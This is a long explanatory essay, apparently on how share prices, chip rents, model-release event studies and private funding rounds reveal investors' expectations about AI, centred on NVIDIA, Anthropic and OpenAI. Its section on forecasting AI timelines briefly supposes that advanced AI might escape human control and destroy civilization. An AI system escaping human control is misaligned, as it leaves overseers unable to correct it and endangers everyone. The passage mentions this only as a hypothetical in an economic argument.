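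Resale prices show a steeper loss of value with age. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a project that built a working AI system from discarded chips, tracked chip prices on eBay. By March 2026, an A100 sold for $1,900, 84% below its original price, and the older V100 sold for $60, a fall of 99%. The A100 was then almost six years old, and a company that spread its cost evenly over six years would have written off about 97% of it. The A100's resale price therefore does not suggest that six years is too long to spread the cost over.

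Longer-lasting chips affect NVIDIA's sales in two opposite ways. They reduce replacement sales. If customers own 100 chips and want to have 20% more a year later, they buy 30 if 10 wear out that year, rather than 40 if 20 do. But a longer life also makes each chip a better investment. For a customer who requires a 10% return, a $40,000 chip must earn about $16,100 a year if it lasts three years, but only about $9,200 if it lasts six, before electricity and other running costs. More data centers are worth building when each chip has to earn less. Rajgopal warns against considering only the age of the chips, because an old chip that still works may never have earned enough to justify its price.

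### What chip rents add

Chip rents are a more direct sign of demand than NVIDIA's share price. An hourly rent is what customers pay for compute now, so interpreting it doesn't require a discount rate or a guess about NVIDIA's future profit margin. If customers rent the $40,000 chip around the clock, $9,200 a year works out to about $1.05 an hour, and $16,100 a year to about $1.84.

Chip rental prices rose during 2026, even for old chips. The hourly price of an H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022, went from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to the data company Silicon Data's figures in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The neocloud Nebius then raised its list prices by 17% to 21% from October 1, and set the H100 at $4.50 an hour, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports.

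The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using another company's data, found larger increases for some newer chips. Its figures for the year to date showed rents up 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, but only 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Every chip it tracked rented for more than it would have if its price had declined evenly over six years. Silicon Data's figures for the B200 imply a rise of less than a fifth by August. The sources agree that rents rose, but they give investors little reliable evidence of how much. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in AI companies, so it benefits from good news about demand.

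Chip rents can rise because supply is short or because demand is strong, and they reflect only current conditions. High rents encourage companies to build more capacity, which can bring rents down later. Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights estimates that data center operators have committed to 171 gigawatts of new capacity, while the forecasts he has collected average 83 gigawatts of extra demand for AI computing by 2030. Some announced projects will probably never go ahead, but the prospect of excess capacity helps explain how chip rents could rise while NVIDIA's shares fell in autumn 2026, since most of a share's value depends on profits after the current shortage.

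### Competition from Google's and Amazon's chips

Compute can also grow without NVIDIA. Wachter and Wachter base part of their 2027 spending estimate on contracts under which OpenAI will use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and Anthropic will use five. They also count agreements for Alphabet to supply several gigawatts of Google's TPU chips. The Trainium contracts total seven gigawatts, which is close to the nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell infrastructure that NVIDIA's customers were using in February 2026. At the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter use, seven gigawatts would cost about $88 billion.

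NVIDIA may already be getting a smaller share of hyperscalers' budgets. Its sales to them rose 71% in the year to October 2026, while the five companies' capital expenditure was on course to rise 98% for the calendar year. The periods differ, and costlier memory or buildings could explain some of the gap. NVIDIA's sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises grew 195%, which made up for the difference, but these customers include neoclouds that depend on borrowed money.

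Rival chips can hurt NVIDIA even when customers keep buying from it. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. If NVIDIA has to cut the price by 20% to keep the customer, its profit on the chip falls 27%, from $75 to $55. When an analyst asked in November whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, finance chief Colette Kress largely sidestepped the question, according to Tom's Hardware.

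### Working backwards from the price

NVIDIA's shares closed at $138.81 on December 4, 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Dec. 4* (2026). With about 24.2 billion shares, the company was worth $3.36 trillion. UA.News' *Nvidia falls to fourth by US market value* gave a similar value, $3.4 trillion, two weeks earlier. The calculation below uses that rounder figure.

An investor who requires a return of 10% a year needs the company's market value to grow from $3.4 trillion to $5.48 trillion in five years (3.4 × 1.1⁵). If the market then values the company at 15 times yearly profit, that profit has to be $365 billion. Profit in the latest quarter was already running at $261 billion a year, so it would have to grow by 40% over five years, or about 7% a year. In the year to October 2026, profit grew by 105%.

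Mint reports that in late November NVIDIA traded at 9.8 times the profit that analysts expected over the next twelve months. Its market value was $3.4 trillion, so analysts expected a profit of about $347 billion. If they are right, profit needs almost no growth in the following four years to justify the share price. Investors apparently either doubted the forecasts or expected the boom in chip sales to level off soon.

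The result depends heavily on the two assumptions, as this table of implied yearly profit in five years shows:

| Required return | Price of 10 times profit | Price of 15 times profit | Price of 25 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | $500 billion | $333 billion | $200 billion |
| 10% a year | $548 billion | $365 billion | $219 billion |
| 15% a year | $684 billion | $456 billion | $274 billion |

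Gordon's formula helps in choosing a column. If investors require a 10% return and NVIDIA pays out four fifths of its profit, a price of 15 times the next year's profit implies growth of about 4.7% a year from then on, while 25 times implies 6.8% and 10 times implies 2%. In the right-hand column, NVIDIA's profit could shrink over the next five years and still justify today's price, but only if investors in 2031 expected it to grow quickly for a very long time.

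Shareholder payouts reduce the profit NVIDIA would need to earn. The company returned $28.1 billion in the quarter through share buybacks and dividends, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If it kept up that pace and investors earned 10% on the money, the profit required in five years would fall from $365 billion to about $319 billion.

The starting point, a yearly profit pace of $261 billion, is less certain than it looks. In the previous quarter, NVIDIA's official profit was $2.46 per share, but only $2.22 on the adjusted measure it also publishes. If the same gap applied to the latest quarter, the yearly pace would be about $236 billion. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses* reports that the company also delayed its formal quarterly report in December after finding weaknesses in its financial controls, though it said these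 had caused no errors in its published results.

A share price also averages over very different futures. Investors who did not mind risk would pay about the same for a certain profit of $365 billion as for an even chance of $600 billion or $130 billion. A moderate price can therefore occur when all investors expect a moderate outcome, or when some expect a boom and others a crash.

### What the spending implies about economic growth

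Wachter and Wachter use the jump in investment to infer how much more productive managers think AI capital has become. They reason that profit-seeking companies invest only what they expect to earn back. In their model, the stock of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Their actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. If m is the factor by which productivity has risen, then:

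2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

The 0.25 covers a year of wear on the old stock, m − 1 covers the expansion, and the last term covers three years of wear on the larger stock. Solving the equation gives an m of about 2.7, so managers are behaving as if AI capital had become 2.7 times as productive. An advantage of this method over working backwards from a share price is that the discount rate cancels out, as long as it did not change between the two periods. The estimate is also fairly robust to the spending forecast for 2027. If spending that year only equaled the $755 billion for 2026, m would still be about 2.4.

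A single jump of this size adds about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, spread over several years. This estimate is based on money that companies have spent or seem likely to spend. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with economist Daron Acemoglu's much lower 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. They then suppose that in both 2029 and 2030 there is a 50% chance of another jump as large as the first. If both happen, the extra growth by 2030 comes to 58 percentage points, and AI makes up 39% of the economy. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and the companies' investment plans provide no direct evidence for it.

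For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, paid dividends worth 1.06% of their market value. With a discount rate of about 8%, Gordon's formula implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. A jump that multiplies productivity by 2.7 raises it by 169%, so a 4% chance of one each year produces average growth of 7%. This calculation attributes all dividend growth to AI. If ordinary economic growth accounted for 2 of the 7 percentage points, the yearly chance of a jump would be about 3%. The dividend figure also leaves out share buybacks, which many companies use to return much of their profit to shareholders.

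Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as they were when they laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win the whole market. To test the effect of that hope, they repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain was still 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle, so even a company that expected to win the whole market would need AI to become much more productive to justify its plans. But the test still assumes that each company's own forecast is sound, so it cannot rule out that the companies are all making the same mistake.

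### Can share prices forecast AI timelines?

Some economists argue that share prices are useless for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive (an "AI timeline"), even if they give some information about spending. If advanced AI escaped human control and destroyed civilization, shares would be worth nothing, so investors who expected that soon would not bid them up. If advanced AI went well, governments might still tax away or seize the profits. The gains could also go to a company whose shares the public cannot buy. This last objection has weakened since Anthropic listed its shares in autumn 2026, although OpenAI remains private.

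Interest rates make the problem worse. People who expect to be much richer want to spend more now and save less, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The earlier $100 share price was based on growth of 5% and a discount rate of 9%. If AI raises growth to 7% and the discount rate to 11%, the price stays the same. If the discount rate rises to 12%, the price falls to $80, even though investors have become more optimistic about profits. Rates rise more than growth does if people strongly prefer to keep their spending steady from year to year.

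In Wachter and Wachter's model, the discount rate also rises, mainly because investors require a higher return for the risk of holding shares. That extra return rises by about 3 percentage points, and the interest rate on safe assets rises by about half a point. If the required return for NVIDIA rose from 10% to 13.5%, its current market value would imply a profit of about $427 billion in five years instead of $365 billion. Investors could therefore become more optimistic about AI even if the share price did not change.

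Matthew Barnett, who had proposed using semiconductor shares to follow expectations about AI, replied that the useful measure is their price relative to other shares. A higher discount rate lowers the value of nearly all companies, so comparing share prices removes much of its effect. In the example above, suppose a chip maker and an ordinary company both start at $100, and the discount rate rises from 9% to 11%. If AI raises expected growth to 8% for the chip maker and 6% for the ordinary company, the chip maker's shares rise to $133 and the ordinary company's fall to $80, so the chip maker's relative price rises by two thirds. Barnett also argued that most important semiconductor companies are publicly traded and hard for private rivals to displace. NVIDIA's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year after his original proposal.

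Barnett's reply on interest rates is convincing, but the effect does not cancel completely for a fast-growing chip maker, because shares that depend on distant profits lose more when the discount rate rises. His measure is also better at detecting expected demand for chips than expected progress in AI. NVIDIA's relative price can fall because customers switch to TPUs, because chips last longer, or for reasons unrelated to technology. On December 4, NVIDIA lost about $285 billion of market value after reports of its late filing and of OpenAI's weak sales. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that the whole market fell by only about 1.5%. Comparing NVIDIA with other shares therefore removes little of its drop.

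Relative prices may also overstate the chance of transformative AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper whose analysis and text were produced by AI agents, argues that investors may value AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI displaces most workers and $50 otherwise, and investors put the chance of displacement at 10%. The share's expected value is $65. But if investors expect a dollar to be twice as useful to them if they lose their wages, they will pay about $77. Someone who ignored the insurance value would infer from that price an 18% chance of displacement. The paper adds that the risk of extinction reduces the extra amount investors will pay, because they would not be alive to benefit from the shares.

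We can't work out when investors expect transformative AI from NVIDIA's share price alone, even if we know exactly how much of the price comes from that expectation. Suppose transformative AI would add $10 trillion to NVIDIA's value on the day it arrived. At a discount rate of 10%, that gain is worth $6.2 trillion today if it is certain to come in five years, and $3.9 trillion if it is certain to come in ten. A 30% chance in five years therefore adds about as much to the share price as a 48% chance in ten years. To tell the two apart, we would need a second market measure that responds differently to the date, such as the difference in yield between five-year and ten-year bonds.

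## How shares react when new AI models are released

A share price reflects many beliefs about AI, but a model release gives investors specific information on a known date. Price changes around that date can show how investors interpreted the news. Other news often arrives at the same time, so averages over many releases are more reliable than any single reaction.

### Shares that rise when people use more AI

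In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked for companies whose fortunes depend on AI without choosing them in advance. They used data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 models from many developers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, its users consumed 380 trillion tokens, and weekly use rose from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion. But OpenRouter handled only about 2% of the world's AI use in spring 2026, and software developers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

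The team combined weekly growth in tokens, dollars spent and active users into one index. For each US company, they then estimated an AI beta, which is how much the share price tended to rise in weeks when the index rose, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. Each estimate uses only the latest 13 weeks, so it can change as investors change their minds about who gains from AI.

Every week, Borri and colleagues sorted about 3,400 companies into fifths by AI beta and recorded their returns over the following week. In weeks when AI use grew one standard deviation faster than average, share returns were about 2.9% higher in the top fifth and about 3.4% lower in the bottom fifth. Over 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, the top fifth earned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the bottom fifth, or about 31 percentage points a year before compounding. The true weekly gap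 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.19 to 1.02 percentage points.

The boom in chip shares explains some of the gap. When the team accounted for chip makers' returns in estimating each company's beta, the gap shrank to 35.0 basis points. After a further adjustment for traits that often affect returns, such as company size and profitability, it was about 30 basis points, which could be due to chance. The gap was more robust when the team controlled for technology shares in general or for funds that invest in AI.

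The individual rankings are odd. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, has the highest average beta in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest. AMD sells AI chips, yet its beta is among the most negative. Each estimate uses only 13 weeks of data, so many companies are probably in the wrong fifth by chance. These errors would normally shrink the gap between the fifths, so they don't explain why it exists. But they do make any one company's AI beta a poor guide to its business.

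### What happens around a release

The team collected 29 model releases from five frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other developers. From the day of a frontier release to five trading days later, the top fifth of these shares beat the bottom fifth by 1.7%. The standard adjustments reduce this to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant.

High-beta shares also outperformed in ordinary weeks, by an average of 60.4 basis points, so about 0.7 percentage points of the 1.7% gap would have occurred anyway over six trading days. That leaves roughly one percentage point for the release itself. By the same comparison, the response to other developers' models appears very small. The gap reached about 2% over the 16 trading days around those releases, compared with an average of about 1.9% over any 16 trading days.

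The gap starts to open before a frontier model is announced, and reaches about 3.5% over the period from five days before the announcement to about five days after. Leaks, early access for testers and published hints could all produce this pattern. Andrews and Farboodi found similar early movements in bond yields.

The weekly gap between the fifths was 51.6 basis points with betas estimated from the use of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. With betas from open-weight models, it was 23.0 basis points, which isn't clearly different from zero. The gap was also much smaller in developed markets outside the United States, at 10.0 basis points a week, and there was no clear gap in emerging markets. Investors seem to have cared most about the models that businesses pay most for, and about companies close to where labs develop and sell them.

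### Reward for risk or repeated good news?

High-beta shares may have earned more because they are riskier. They lose value when AI use grows slowly, and investors who already own a lot of AI shares would then suffer several losses at once. These investors will hold more high-beta shares only if the price is low enough to give them a higher average return. If this explanation is right, high-beta shares should keep earning more for as long as they remain riskier.

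Investors may instead have underestimated AI repeatedly. Suppose that AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly in each quarter, and that high-beta shares beat the others by 8% in a fast quarter and trail them by 8% in a slow one. Their expected gain over the others is zero. But if AI happens to advance quickly in six of eight quarters, the high-beta shares beat the others by 32% over two years, and none of that gain is a reward for risk. The chance of at least six fast quarters in eight is about one in seven.

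The timing of the gains helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. The gap falls from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points a week when weeks with frontier releases are excluded. If the 29 releases fell in 29 different weeks, the gap averaged about 1.3% in those weeks, which made up about a quarter of all weeks but produced 58% of the total. A steady reward for risk would not be so concentrated, so rising expectations probably explain much of the gap around releases.

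The remaining 34.3 basis points, or about 18% a year, could be a reward for risk, or could come from good news that arrived between releases, such as company earnings or figures on AI use. US shares as a whole have historically earned around 6% a year more than safe assets, so 18% for one kind of risk would be surprisingly high. Borri and colleagues leave both explanations open. Telling them apart would take a longer record that includes periods when AI disappointed investors.

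*Hedging the Singularity* argues that investors value AI shares as insurance against losing their wages. People accept a poor average return on insurance, so on this argument high-beta shares should have earned less than others, but they earned more. Either few investors bought them as insurance, or good news about AI raised their returns by more than demand for insurance lowered them.

### Who gained from ChatGPT

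AI beta shows which shares rise with AI use, but not why. One possible reason is that AI can do some of a company's work more cheaply. To explore this in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) took 19,265 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations and had an OpenAI model judge whether a worker with tools like ChatGPT could do each task in half the time or less without losing quality. They then used public employee profiles from sites such as LinkedIn to estimate how much of each company's work consisted of such tasks.

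OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the next two weeks, shares in the fifth of companies whose workforces were most exposed to AI outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by 44 basis points a day, or about 5% in total, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and Finance* (2024). The gap kept widening for weeks and exceeded 9% by the end of March 2023. Investors apparently needed time to work out what the product meant, so a study of only the first day or two would have missed most of the effect.

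These winners were mainly companies that could use AI, whether or not they sold it. In the revised version of the paper, the effect was stronger for companies with more data and was separate from any benefit to their products. The companies' later hiring and profits suggest that AI was replacing some of their workers' tasks, which would lower their wage costs.

Companies do not always keep savings of this kind. Finance companies as a group lost value after ChatGPT's release, though those with highly exposed workforces did much better than the rest. In real estate, the more exposed companies did worse. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that new competitors may displace some established companies there. If AI makes a service cheap to provide, an existing provider saves on wages but may have to cut its prices.

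ChatGPT's release may not explain the whole gap in returns, because on the same day the chair of the US Federal Reserve signaled in a speech that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. Adjusting for the whole market removes only the average effect of that speech. Companies with exposed workforces tend to have few physical assets and high valuations, so the prospect of lower rates may have lifted their shares more than those of other companies. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces this problem, and the gap was still about 40 basis points a day.

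By 2024, investors seem to have expected different companies to benefit from AI. Borri and colleagues averaged AI betas by occupation and found almost no relation between those averages and measures of which tasks AI can do, including the scores from the ChatGPT study. Occupations that rely on communication and persuasion had higher betas, while those that rely on analysis had lower ones. In 2022, investors may have expected AI to help companies that employ many analysts, and later may have expected it to compete with them. But the comparison relies on industry averages and noisy betas, which could also hide a real relationship.

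### Inferring productivity gains from share prices

If investors expect AI to make some workers more productive, share prices should reflect the size of the gain they expect. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab, 2026) tries to estimate this expected gain for software engineering from the way companies' shares move with an index of AI shares.

For example, suppose a company is worth $10 billion and spends $500 million a year on programmers. If that cost grows 1% a year and the discount rate is 11%, the present value of all future programming costs is $5 billion by Gordon's formula. After good news about AI, the company's shares rise 5% more than those of a similar company that employs no programmers. That extra 5% is worth $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion, so investors seem to expect the same programming work to cost 10% less.

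This calculation holds only if the company keeps the savings. If competition forces it to pass half of them on to customers, the same 5% rise implies that programming will cost 20% less. For a company that sells software, the calculation can fail completely, because the tools that help its programmers also help its rivals and customers write their own software.

Researchers can compare such estimates with programmers' actual output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they adopted successive kinds of AI tools. By the time they used agents that work on their own, they were saving 180% more changes to their code, but they were working on only 50% more projects and publishing only 30% more software releases. An investor who used the 180% figure to estimate the gain in finished software would overestimate it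 sixfold.

### When better AI lowers share prices

Shares in publishing, information and computing companies rose after ChatGPT was released. But in February 2026, shares in many software companies fell after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude models take on legal and other office work. Later that month, Citrini Research published a fictional report dated June 2028, in which AI had worked so well that it caused mass unemployment and mortgage defaults. The S&P 500 and shares in the software company Datadog fell that day, while shares in the grocery chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. Investors were also dealing with news about US tariffs, so the report was probably not the only cause.

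A software company's shares can fall sharply on such news even if it has not lost any customers. In the earlier example, a $100 share will pay $4 next year, with expected growth of 5%. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3% because they worry that customers will build their own tools with AI, the share's value falls to $67, even though next year's payout is still $4.

The software shares may have fallen because investors had become more confident in AI's abilities and concluded that it would compete with the companies they had invested in. A researcher who used an index of software shares to measure confidence in AI could therefore mistake a rise in confidence for a drop.

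Investors may have overreacted. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) describes a viral blog post that rattled markets by claiming AI would become "a general substitute for cognitive work". Bessen points out that after three years of AI use, the number of software developers was still growing strongly and had reached a record. This is good evidence against the prediction of immediate mass layoffs, but weaker evidence about software companies' profits. Cheaper programming could increase the number of developers and still hurt software sellers, if more of those developers work for the sellers' former customers.

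### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, show how differently investors can react to similar news. The broad US share indexes fell by almost the same amount in both cases, but different companies lost value. The table gives the changes Taboga reports for each window, along with the models' prices.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
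| Release | January 20, 2025 | July 16, 2026 |
| Window for share prices | January 24–27, 2025 | July 15–17, 2026 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15.00 |
| Price of a leading US rival | $60.00 (OpenAI o1-preview) | $30.00 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX, the main chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
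| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

OpenAI's o1-preview cost 27 times as much per output token as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek said the computing for R1's base model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and later said the reinforcement learning stage had cost $294,000. The Stanford AI Index estimated that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had cost about $170 million. Most of these figures came from DeepSeek, and outside analysts doubted them, but investors had to consider whether good models needed far fewer chips than labs were ordering.

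Shares reacted late. R1 had been available for four days before its event window began, and an event study of the release day would have found little reaction. In December, DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure, the most alarming number in its technical reports, so anyone reading them had a month to act on it.

Kimi K3 gave investors much less reason to expect lower costs. Its price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast. Taboga therefore reads its release as news about competition.

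The losses fit this reading. NVIDIA fell almost twice as much as the chip index in the R1 window, but less than the index in the Kimi K3 window. Meta and Amazon, which buy large amounts of compute and would save money if AI needed less of it, rose slightly after R1 and fell after Kimi K3. The heaviest losses in July 2026 fell on labs in the same position as Moonshot, such as Zhipu AI, which until then had the highest-scoring open-weight model. Alibaba's shares barely moved. It also develops open-weight models, but it can earn money from them through its large cloud and shopping business.

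Taboga warns against treating these percentages as the effects of the releases, because they are raw price changes and other news came out during both windows. He measures from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so the R1 figures cover one trading day and the Kimi K3 figures cover two. General market news can't easily explain the 35.1% fall in Zhipu's shares, but other causes could entirely account for the smaller changes, such as NVIDIA's 4.6%.

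### Does cheaper AI need fewer chips?

In January 2025, investors feared that if a lab could train and run a good model with a fraction of the usual compute, the chip sales forecasts that supported NVIDIA's share price were too high. They could have reason to sell even if they thought this was only possible. For example, if efficient AI would halve NVIDIA's value, a 34% chance of that happening would be enough to lower the share price by 17%.

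Whether the fear was reasonable depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts to check and 50,000 emails to sort each month, and checking a contract is worth $5 to it while sorting an email is worth 20 cents. At $1 per task, it uses AI only for the contracts and spends $1,000 a month. When the price falls to 10 cents, it sorts the emails too and spends $5,100. But if it had only 5,000 emails, its spending would fall to $600. At a tenth of the price, spending rises only if the number of tasks grows more than tenfold.

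Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε. If use grows in proportion to price^(−ε), spending changes in proportion to price^(1−ε), so a lower price raises spending only when ε is greater than 1. With an elasticity of 1.2, a tenfold fall in price raises use about 16-fold and spending by 58%. With an elasticity of 0.8, use rises about sixfold and spending falls by 37%. The actual elasticity is unknown, and a modest difference in it determines whether a more efficient model is good or bad news for chip makers.

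In these examples, chip demand rises and falls with spending only if the price drops entirely because each task uses less compute. A price can also drop because the seller accepts a lower profit. Each task then takes as much compute as before, so any new use increases demand for chips. By this reasoning, price cuts caused by another competitor, such as Moonshot, should help NVIDIA even though they hurt other labs.

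The research group Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen very rapidly. Haskel (2026) reports price declines of about 30% for AI services as a whole, after adjusting for quality. The two findings measure different things, because Epoch AI holds ability fixed, while many customers switch to better and more expensive models as soon as they appear.

Demand for chips rose after R1. NVIDIA's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. The five largest hyperscalers spent roughly $380 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, and were on course to spend about twice as much in 2026. On OpenRouter, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share from the top four US labs' closed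 models fell from 64% to 23%, but people used almost 40 times as many tokens from those models.

Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. The figures are consistent with that, but they do not prove that cheaper models caused the growth. Labs were also adopting long reasoning and agents, which use many more tokens per task, and hyperscalers were competing with one another. NVIDIA's sales might have grown even faster if models had become better without becoming more efficient.

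Token counts also exaggerate the growth in computing work. By April 2026, AI agents accounted for about half of OpenRouter's tokens. An agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and the provider can reuse stored calculations for that text. These reused tokens rose from almost none to 40–50% of the total. For chip makers, revenue is therefore better evidence of demand than token counts.

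Investors who sold NVIDIA shares in January 2025 because they expected chip sales to fall were wrong about the following year and a half. They were right that a given task would need less compute, but they underestimated how many more tasks people would find for AI and how much more work each task would involve.

### Capability, cost and the number of suppliers

These cases suggest that whether a share rises or falls depends on what investors learn from a release. News that AI can do more tends to raise the share prices of companies that can use or supply the new ability and lower those of companies whose products it could replace. News that AI needs less compute helps companies that buy compute, but hurts chip makers if investors expect the savings in compute to outweigh any increase in AI use. News of another supplier mainly hurts labs that sell a similar model and have no other business.

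One release can bring all three kinds of news. R1 was a capable model that cost little to run and came from a lab few investors had heard of. Suppose its release led investors to expect AI to do 10% more tasks, with each task needing 25% less compute. Expected demand for chips would fall to 1.10 × 0.75, or 82.5%, of its previous level. NVIDIA's shares would then fall even though investors were more optimistic about what AI could do.

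Averages over many releases can hide such differences. DeepSeek is one of the five frontier providers in the study by Borri and colleagues, so their 1.7% average mixes models that impressed investors with their abilities and models that surprised them with their low cost. The rule may also rely too much on hindsight, since it comes from a few episodes whose outcomes were already known. A fair test would classify each release by price, test scores and developer before looking at share prices, and then check whether the shares moved as predicted. With 29 frontier releases, each group would contain about ten, and a group's average reaction would have to be around 2 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

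## How private funding rounds price AI companies

Before November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI traded on a stock exchange, so the main prices for these labs came from private funding rounds. In these rounds, a company sells new shares to investors of its choice at a negotiated price. That price reflects far fewer investors' opinions than NVIDIA's share price, and it depends more on the terms of the deal.

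### What a post-money valuation means

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Investors bought about 6.7% of the company, and the $965 billion comes from pricing every share at what they paid for the new ones. A post-money valuation also includes the cash just raised. TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before they put in $122 billion, which brought the post-money valuation to $852 billion.

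Multiplying one price by the total number of shares makes sense only if all the shares are alike. Investors in private rounds usually get preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. For example, if someone buys the company, preferred shareholders can often take back what they invested before anyone else gets paid. If the price is high, they convert their shares into common shares and take their percentage instead.

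Suppose a startup has 90 million common shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $10 each. It raises $100 million, and its post-money valuation, which counts every share at $10, is $1 billion. A buyer will later pay either $1.5 billion or $50 million for the company, with equal probability. In the good case, the new investors convert to common shares and receive 10%, or $150 million. In the bad case, they take the whole $50 million, because preferred shares are repaid first. Their average payout is $100 million, so $10 a share was a fair price. But the company is worth only $775 million on average, and a common share only $7.50, so the post-money valuation is 29% too high.

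Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated the fair value of 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, using the terms in their legal filings. The companies' post-money valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double fair value. Most of the 135 companies had given their latest investors major protections.

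There is little reason to apply the average overstatement of 48% to any one company, because the protections attached to preferred shares are worth most when a sale at a low price is likely. Applying it to Anthropic would put the company's fair value in May at about $650 billion. Anthropic's listing six months later gave a direct price for shares without those protections, since preferred shares usually become common shares when a company lists on an exchange.

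### Why optimists set the price

A company raising money privately needs only enough investors to fill the round. Suppose 20 funds can each invest $10 billion, and their estimates of a lab's value run from $500 billion to $1,450 billion in steps of $50 billion. The average estimate is $975 billion. To raise $60 billion, the lab needs six funds, and the sixth most optimistic puts its value at $1.2 trillion. The lab can therefore sell shares at a $1.2 trillion valuation, even though 14 of the 20 funds think that is too much.

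The funds that think the lab is worth $500 billion can only stay out, because they have no practical way to bet against a private company. If the lab were listed, they could borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back for less if the price fell. A larger round reduces the optimists' influence on the price. To raise $120 billion, the lab would need 12 funds and could set a valuation no higher than $900 billion. The optimists may also be right. An investor who turned down Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 because the average fund found it expensive would have missed a very large gain.

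Some investors also have a reason to pay more than they think the shares are worth. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends $6 billion of it on the chip maker's products. If the chip maker keeps 56 cents of each dollar of sales, as NVIDIA does, it earns about $3.4 billion, so its shares in the lab need to be worth only $6.6 billion for it to break even. This works only if the lab would otherwise have bought fewer of its chips. During a shortage, the chip maker can sell everything it produces to other customers, so the investment brings in few extra sales.

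Suppliers provided much of the money in the largest rounds. In OpenAI's March 2026 round, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and NVIDIA $30 billion, together about two thirds of the total. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon would pay that part only if one of these happened, so its promise is weaker evidence for the valuation than cash would be. Anthropic's May round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had promised earlier, as well as money from the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

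Investing can also secure a customer. When Amazon raised its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion in late 2024, its cloud division became the lab's "primary cloud and training partner", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*. The financial return alone was ample. After further investments, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic when the lab went public, a stake worth about $159 billion at the offer price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

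### How much of the rise revenue explains

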